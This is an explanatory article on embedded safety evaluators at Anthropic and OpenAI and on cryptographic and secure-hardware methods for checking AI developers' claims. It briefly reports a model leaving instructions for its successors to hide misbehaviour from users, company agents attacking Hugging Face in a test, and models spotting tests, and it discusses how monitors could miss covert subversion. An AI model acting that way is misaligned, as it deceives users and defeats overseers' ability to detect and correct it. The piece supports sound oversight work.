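In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily admitted embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal material. The companies negotiated what the evaluators could see and publish, whereas US bank examiners get their access from the law. Amodei made Anthropic's commitment on 12 September, in the essay that called for slower development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access".

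### From the pledges to the contracts

OpenAI had admitted outsiders before, under tight conditions. METR and Redwood researchers spent three weeks there in July and August, with an escort on site and OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI first allowed two days on site for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

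The September pledges left the terms open, and the negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators might take what they learned to competitors. The conflict is hard to avoid, since details of how a company trained a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence about the model's risks.

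On 14 October, METR published the terms it wanted. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

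### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

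A favourable report from the lowest tier is weak evidence because the company must approve its publication. If a company can block unfavourable reports, readers may see only favourable ones, however many faults the evaluators find. Anthropic itself says that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio does not yet have freedom to publish, though Anthropic has said it will consider giving the group broader rights after the review.

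METR's six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network).

Each exclusion has an ordinary justification but could also hide something relevant to safety. A model might misbehave mainly when customers use it. A company could try to shield an awkward discussion by involving its lawyers, though privilege is supposed to protect only legal advice. Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share the architecture, after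 internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

METR keeps the team's work separate even from its own researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets but makes it harder for colleagues at METR to check whether the team has grown too close to Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms look better for readers than those of METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research, from which Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but how much better depends on what the categories cover. METR needs information about computing power and training to judge how fast the company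 is moving, and Anthropic considers that information commercially sensitive.

### Apollo's four claims

Each of OpenAI's agreements covers a narrower question. Apollo is to send six people for four months to look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, for instance by weakening the controls on its successors. OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions during training for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

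The blogger thezvi, whose name is Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the claims that Apollo will assess in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In plainer words, they are:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

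The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan without leaving visible reasoning, a clean record may only mean that nobody noticed. Evidence from internal use is a valuable addition to evidence from tests, because some models recognise when they are being tested. To check the first claim, Apollo needs the training records. For example, it could check whether attempts that concealed a mistake earned higher scores than attempts that admitted one.

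These claims partly address Cotra's complaint that AI companies don't make safety claims that anyone could cleanly refute. One documented attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third claim. The second is vaguer, because people can disagree about which tests count as strong.

OpenAI will give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, and records of reinforcement learning that include the models' reasoning and scores. It can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo would struggle to enforce this, since an embarrassing file may also contain trade secrets.

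Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment needs employee-level access, so that evaluators can find evidence even if a developer tries to hide it. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only someone with the training data and logs can tell whether the developer trained it to do well on that test.

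### Approved staff and attestation

OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee therefore can't report a problem to Apollo's team without the company knowing.

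Apollo can't freely publish what approved employees tell it either. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally attests that it is true, or if Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule has some advantages, because employees misremember things and pass on rumours, and a false formal statement would be more serious for OpenAI than a careless remark by an engineer. But it is most restrictive when an employee knows something that no record shows, which is when interviews are most useful. Readers would then learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not whether it was false or merely embarrassing.

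### Transluce, METR and Goodfire

In a six-week pilot starting in early December, Transluce is assessing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored. Under the terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought, many transcripts from training and testing, and some of the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

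Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed deception in an unreleased one, the public report would include only the first finding. Yet a company's newest models are often unreleased, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A favourable report from this pilot would therefore be evidence about released models only.

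Transluce will still give an unredacted copy of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers can't keep a bad result from those directors. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run, sample checkpoints and examine the records of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed in October. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

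Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Its work might well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't designed to verify OpenAI's claims for outsiders.

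The terms of three of the arrangements compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and data | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and records | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
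| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Choice of evaluators | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person it sends |
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | None; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |
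| Redaction and publication | No veto; Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories | Two reports; OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information, including evidence | One report; OpenAI may request cuts of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | METR can say publicly whether a cut was justified | Apollo can say that OpenAI refused an attestation, and explain how cuts affect its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and the board's safety committee |

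### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. It confirmed the dismissals on 1 October. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. In a published letter, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers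 in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, but that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied that it had fired anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They said an investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI declined to argue the details in public, and METR declined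 to comment.

Both sides link some of the alleged violations to work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did so in its first statement, reported in AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. They disagree about whether the employees did anything wrong, and outsiders can't settle that while OpenAI keeps its evidence private. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI named in November.

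The dismissals could still make embedded evaluation less useful. The three warned that their firing had discouraged former colleagues from speaking up, and employees who don't know what they may share will probably tell an evaluator less. A written rule would help whichever account of the dismissals is true. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to this, because it names the excluded categories and encourages staff to share everything else.

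### The right to disclose refusals and redactions

All these agreements let the company withhold something, so the value of a report depends partly on what the evaluators can say about the omissions. Readers of METR and Redwood's summary of their summer work at OpenAI can't tell whether OpenAI removed nothing, a few technical details or an important finding.

Readers can learn a lot from whether a company refused an evaluator's request. Suppose 20 out of every 100 companies have a serious problem, and evaluators ask each company for the record that would reveal it. Companies with a problem refuse 80% of the time, and companies without one refuse 20% of the time, to protect trade secrets. Each group then produces 16 refusals, so learning of a refusal should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a problem from 20% to 50%. Learning that the company handed over the record should lower it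 to about 6%, even before the reader hears what the evaluators found. If the contract keeps refusals secret, the estimate stays at 20%.

Evaluators' right to report refusals also changes how companies behave. A company that could otherwise refuse without consequence has a reason to do so only when keeping the secret is worth the suspicion.

But readers learn little from a refusal if every company refuses routinely. If companies without a problem also refused 80% of the time, a refusal would leave the estimate at 20%. So evaluators need to do more than report that something is missing. In March, METR (2026), for example, read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions against four criteria.

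Transluce has promised to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Even if the report lists no refusals, Transluce may not have seen everything relevant, because evaluators can't request records they don't know exist. They could learn what to ask for from the company's internal messages or a candid conversation with an employee.

### Complaints about the access, and the replies

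Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could use Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that AI companies had signed in late September, and did not mention what Altman had promised earlier that month.

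OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. But the lack of standards doesn't fully explain why the contracts fall short of the promise, because Anthropic had already announced much broader access for METR a month earlier. On the evidence so far, Altman has not kept his promise, although OpenAI is letting outsiders see much that they couldn't see before.

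Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and approves many of the people involved. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators. Some screening is reasonable because an evaluator could have ties to a competitor, and Transluce's agreement mentions security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as grounds for it. But a company that picks the evaluator, the questions and the interviewees can avoid an unwelcome finding even if it redacts nothing.

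METR's team may also be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners. But John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week."

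Six people can't examine everything, as Krell says, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If a problem affects 1% of records, a team that reads 300 records chosen at random has about a 95% chance of seeing it. If it affects one record in 100,000, the team would have to read about 300,000 for the same chance. A small team can therefore find common failures but will probably miss rare ones. These estimates apply only if the evaluators, not the company, choose the sample.

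AI agents could read far more records than six people can. But Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that such agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

Six people may be enough to answer a narrow question. If all six members of Apollo's team work full time for four months, they will put in about two person-years, roughly four times the effort behind METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months can't end before mid-March.

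### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord. NPR reports that the signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could satisfy that wording without letting evaluators work inside it, and with much less access than METR has at Anthropic.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already shared their internal models' raw chains of thought with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information could appear in the public report. xAI has given METR access to models and free tokens for its research.

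## Can claims be checked without revealing secrets?

Evaluators who work inside an AI company learn its secrets, so the company limits what they can see and publish. Techniques from cryptography and chip design can reduce this conflict by letting a developer prove a specific claim about a model without revealing the confidential material behind it. Some add almost no computing, while others take dozens of times as much as running the model. They work best for narrow technical claims, such as that customers are using the same model an evaluator tested.

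### Commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A developer can publish the fingerprint of a model's weights today and show the weights to an inspector next year. If the inspector computes their fingerprint and it matches the published one, the developer has not substituted other weights. Cryptographers call the published fingerprint a commitment.

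A fingerprint can give away a secret that is easy to guess. If a company committed to the word "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number before hashing and keeps that number private until it reveals the answer.

A developer with a million training records can commit to all of them at once. It hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single fingerprint remains. To reveal one record later, it shows that record and about twenty intermediate hashes, and the other records stay secret. Hashing even a very large model usually takes minutes, so the overhead is negligible.

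Evaluators could use commitments too. If METR published the fingerprint of its unredacted 100-page report on Anthropic, a congressional committee that later obtained the report could confirm that nobody had altered it.

A commitment shows only that a record has not changed since the developer committed to it. The developer could have committed to a false training log, so someone still has to check the log against the training it describes.

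### Re-running a sample of the training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check that nobody breaks agreed rules on training large models. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Monitoring of the chip supply chain would stop anyone from secretly collecting a large number of chips.

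An inspector can test such records by repeating parts of the training. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 segments and, for each one, commits to the starting weights, the data, the settings and the final weights. The inspector then chooses some segments at random, repeats the training in each and compares the results with the committed final weights. The developer must commit before the inspector chooses, or it could record only the chosen segments honestly.

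If a share *f* of the segments is false and the inspector re-runs *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. When 1% are false, re-running 300 gives a 95% chance and takes 3% of the computing used in the original run. Rarer falsehoods take far more work to find:

| False segments out of 10,000 | Segments to re-run for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the run |
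|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.3% |
| 100 | About 300 | 3% |
| 10 | About 2,600 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

A clever cheater would falsify only one segment, as in the bottom row. It could train a model in secret, swap that model's weights into the official run during a single segment and record everything else truthfully. Re-running 300 random segments would then catch it only 3% of the time. But the weights would probably change far more in that segment than in its neighbours, so inspectors should re-run the segments with the largest changes as well as a random sample.

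The calculation assumes that an honest re-run gives the same result as the original. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, adding the same numbers in a different order on AI chips can change the result. The workshop discussed this problem for models answering questions, but training uses the same kind of arithmetic. A developer can use software that fixes the order of operations, or the inspector can accept small differences, which lets a cheater hide small changes among them.

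Differences build up less over shorter segments, but shorter segments require more snapshots. At two bytes per weight, one snapshot of a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes. Ten thousand snapshots would take up 8 million gigabytes, not counting the other values needed to resume training.

The calculation also assumes that the records are complete. If the developer continued training after the last recorded segment, or trained another model elsewhere, every re-run would still match the records. Shavit's chip snapshots and supply-chain monitoring are meant to detect such unrecorded training, but they require far more government involvement than an ordinary audit.

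Re-running a segment also requires the weights and training data, so it has to happen on a machine that both sides trust with the developer's secrets. A cryptographic proof would remove the need for such a machine. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes one for language model training, and research groups at the AViD workshop discussed proving how much computation a training run had used. Proofs about a trained model's answers are more developed than proofs about training.

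### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a language model, the statement might be that a particular reply follows from a particular prompt and from the weights the developer has committed to.

Such proofs are useful because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Much of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications, but a verifier can check a claimed answer with only three million. The verifier picks a column of 1,000 random numbers, multiplies it by the second table and multiplies the result by the first. The verifier then multiplies the claimed answer by the same column. The two results agree if the answer is right and almost certainly differ if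 it is wrong.

Proof systems apply related methods to every step of a model's calculation. The developer commits to the intermediate numbers and then answers random challenges about them, mixing in random values so that its answers reveal nothing about the weights. The challenges can come from a hash of the commitments, so anyone can check the finished proof without talking to the developer.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that produces such proofs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on a single H100, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the developer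 has to repeat it after roughly 16 million requests.

An older system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds when it works on many requests at once. That is more than 5,000 times as fast, though the two systems may not have run on similar hardware.

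Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a competing system and compares it with FlashProve. The main differences are:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion weights, all active |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token | The whole reply, including where it stops |
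| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Time to make a proof | 72 to 94 times as long as processing the prompt | 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens |

The ratios in the last row have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable has lower overhead. FlashProve's baseline is an efficient commercial-style service reading prompts. Writing a reply usually takes more computing per token than reading a prompt, so FlashProve's ratio for written replies may be lower. Sable's overhead costs little for a single request. Solberg puts the cost of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents.

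Sable's larger drawback is that its proofs leak information about a model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model, so the system is currently suited to auditing models whose weights are already public.

### Proving a sample of replies

A developer needs to prove only a small sample of its replies. Suppose it answers 10 million requests of similar length in a day and commits to all of the replies, and an auditor then picks 300 at random and asks for proofs. If the developer had used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, the auditor would have a 95% chance of noticing. At 94 times the computing of an ordinary request, the 300 proofs would use as much as 28,200 requests, or about 0.3% of the day's total.

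So the overhead would not prevent audits of this kind. A more basic problem is that FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, while ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, in which the chip rounds results as it goes. The two versions sometimes rank different tokens first. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's top-ranked choice at every token.

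Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number model and the 16-bit original disagreed on the next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at 6.8%, if disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. An honest company would therefore fail a test that required its ordinary replies to match exactly.

FlashProve has an optional test that checks every token and accepts some that are not the model's first choice. This test gives weaker assurance because another model's reply might also pass. The company could instead serve the whole-number version to customers, as Solberg proposes for Sable, but that version may be less accurate. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests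 of general knowledge and school mathematics.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead checks random pieces of the ordinary floating-point calculation, allowing for normal rounding. With the default settings, a company could do just under half of the work wrongly on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% of the work raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and a proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computing. Song is an independent researcher, and the system is at an early stage. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds of computing on one AI chip. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also replace full proofs with sampling to reduce the computing needed.

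Checking takes far less computation when the verifier has a copy of the model. *TOPLOC*, a method published in 2025, stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the calculation for every 32 new tokens. A verifier can repeat the calculation and compare fingerprints, allowing for differences between chips. This could suit a government institute that already holds the weights, but not a member of the public.

FlashProve also works only with models that activate part of the network for each token, and it hides the weights but not the architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR's embedded team. Anthropic warns that the time it takes to make a proof could leak information about the weights. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's security properties, but it only tested, and did not prove, the fast software that people would use. Ticong reports that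 Anthropic calls the code an unmaintained research artefact and has not announced using it in Claude.

Even so, FlashProve suggests that proofs for very large models are no longer prohibitively slow. An evaluator could eventually use them to confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets, which otherwise requires access to the developer's systems. For now, the developer would have to use the same whole-number version of the model for the test and for its customers.

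### Chips that sign what they run

Secure hardware can provide similar evidence at much lower cost, if the verifier trusts the chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature. When the machine starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the results to produce a statement called an attestation. The chip also encrypts the machine's memory with a temporary key, so the data centre's operator can't read it. Engineers call the protected area an enclave.

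An attestation is useful only if the verifier knows what the software does. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) recommends that anyone be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get exactly the same fingerprint. Otherwise, a verifier would know that the machine was running some fixed program but not whether that program secretly copied data out.

Enclaves let an evaluator run a private test on a developer's private model. Developers want to protect their weights, and evaluators don't want their questions to end up in the next model's training data, which would inflate its score. Some questions, such as those about weapons, may be too sensitive to share. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

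Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that protects both:

1. One side rents a machine with secure chips and starts the agreed software.
2. Each side requests an attestation and confirms that it matches the software it expected.
3. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends the questions and the code that runs the test.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, and the machine runs only code that both have approved.
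5. The machine gives the results to whichever side the two agreed on and then shuts down, destroying the temporary key.

The code may contain trade secrets, so each side can hide parts of it. The software then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. For example, hidden code can add two tables of numbers but cannot open a network connection.

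Secure multi-party computation also lets parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data, and it doesn't require trusting any chip. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that this adds significant overhead, much of it from the messages the parties must exchange. Enclaves are more practical for large models today.

### Pilots of private evaluation

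The nonprofit OpenMined, which develops PySyft software for this kind of work, first tried it on social media. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers studied video-view data from the French platform Dailymotion without seeing it.

In 2024, OpenMined tested a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the test as small-scale, with an open-source model used in place of Anthropic's own. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the data was five rows of a public biology dataset. The test showed that the software could work across two organisations, but neither had any secrets at stake.

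In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that used real secrets. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, among other subjects. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

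The pilot still required considerable trust in Google, which owned the model, ran the data centre and provided the services that signed and checked the attestation. Gemini also relies on proprietary code that would have been too hard to replace for the project, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list. Outsiders also could not rebuild part of the system software exactly. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement. That may be reasonable for a pilot, but it would not satisfy an auditor looking for fraud by Google.

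Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. Both should get easier with repetition, since later evaluators could reuse contracts and code that earlier ones had approved.

The pilot tested a small model on one AI chip, but the largest models need many chips working together. The AViD summary says current secure hardware is generally unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because their weights take up several terabytes of memory. Google plans to extend the method to groups of chips.

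The method protected secrets but gave the evaluators only black-box access. Keeping the questions secret prevents a company from training on them, but a model can still detect that it is being tested. In principle, evaluators could bring white-box tools into the enclave, such as a probe for unspoken awareness of the test, and take out only a score. This would be a more important advance because it could give Apollo some of the access it wants without giving it the weights. The two sides would have to limit how much the evaluators could take out, since enough detailed results might together reveal the weights.

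### Weaknesses of secure hardware

Everyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the secret keys leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips, an attacker could forge signatures for software that never ran. The manufacturer also keeps the lowest layers of software secret, so outsiders can't rebuild them. A flaw in any layer could expose the data.

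Physical attacks are another problem, because the developer or its data-centre provider often has possession of the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that, according to NVIDIA, the secure mode of its H100 chip is not meant to resist "sophisticated physical attacks". The AViD participants discussed enclosures that detect tampering.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who might cheat. An enclave gives good protection to an evaluator who mainly fears that questions will leak into training data by accident, since physical attacks on a chip are deliberate. A government that suspects a rival state of cheating needs much stronger evidence. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip, but they require far more computation and currently cover much less.

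### The limits of a valid proof

All these methods prove that a stated calculation took place, but not that it was the right one. An enclave could prove that a model correctly answered only 10% of an evaluator's questions about biological weapons, but the score would mean little if the model had refused to answer most of them.

Many important claims are not calculations. For example, a proof that Anthropic had added up its figures correctly would not have shown that its August report understated how much AI was speeding up its research.

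A proof about one model also cannot show that no other model exists. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and valid proofs for every reply OpenAI sent its customers that week would not have revealed the attack. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic thinks proofs like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. They could show which declared model produced each output, but a company could break the limit by training another model on undeclared chips.

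## How could rival states verify each other's AI development?

A government can order a search of one of its own companies if it suspects the company of training a secret model, but it needs a rival state's permission to search that state's data centres. The rival has good reasons to refuse, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a site is following the rules may also learn how to attack it, or steal what it holds. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

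### When an agreement is possible

Coe and Vaynman argue that mistrust alone should not prevent an agreement, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect it. If monitoring were perfect, the other side would notice cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. In their model, two states can therefore always reach an agreement if inspections reveal nothing else of military value, however tempting it is to cheat.

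Inspections usually reveal more than whether a state is complying. Monitoring has to be deep enough to deter cheating, but not so deep that the inspecting state would gain more from using what it learned to attack or build up its own forces than from keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

The minimum depth depends on how quickly cheating pays off. Suppose that in each period secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* more to the cheater than the punishment for getting caught. If the attempt fails, monitors notice it with probability *τ*, and if it succeeds, the new weapons reveal themselves. *S* is the value of keeping the agreement, which the cheater loses on discovery. Leaving out the model's discount for later periods, a state has no reason to cheat when

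[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

With *S* = 2, *G* = 8, *k* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.2, monitors have to catch at least 62.5% of failed attempts. If arming is half as likely to succeed in each period, they have to catch only about 22%. If any monitoring able to catch more than half of failed attempts would expose the inspected state to attack, the two states could agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests why AI would be hard to limit. If capability doubles every few months, monitors have little time to notice a violation before it succeeds.

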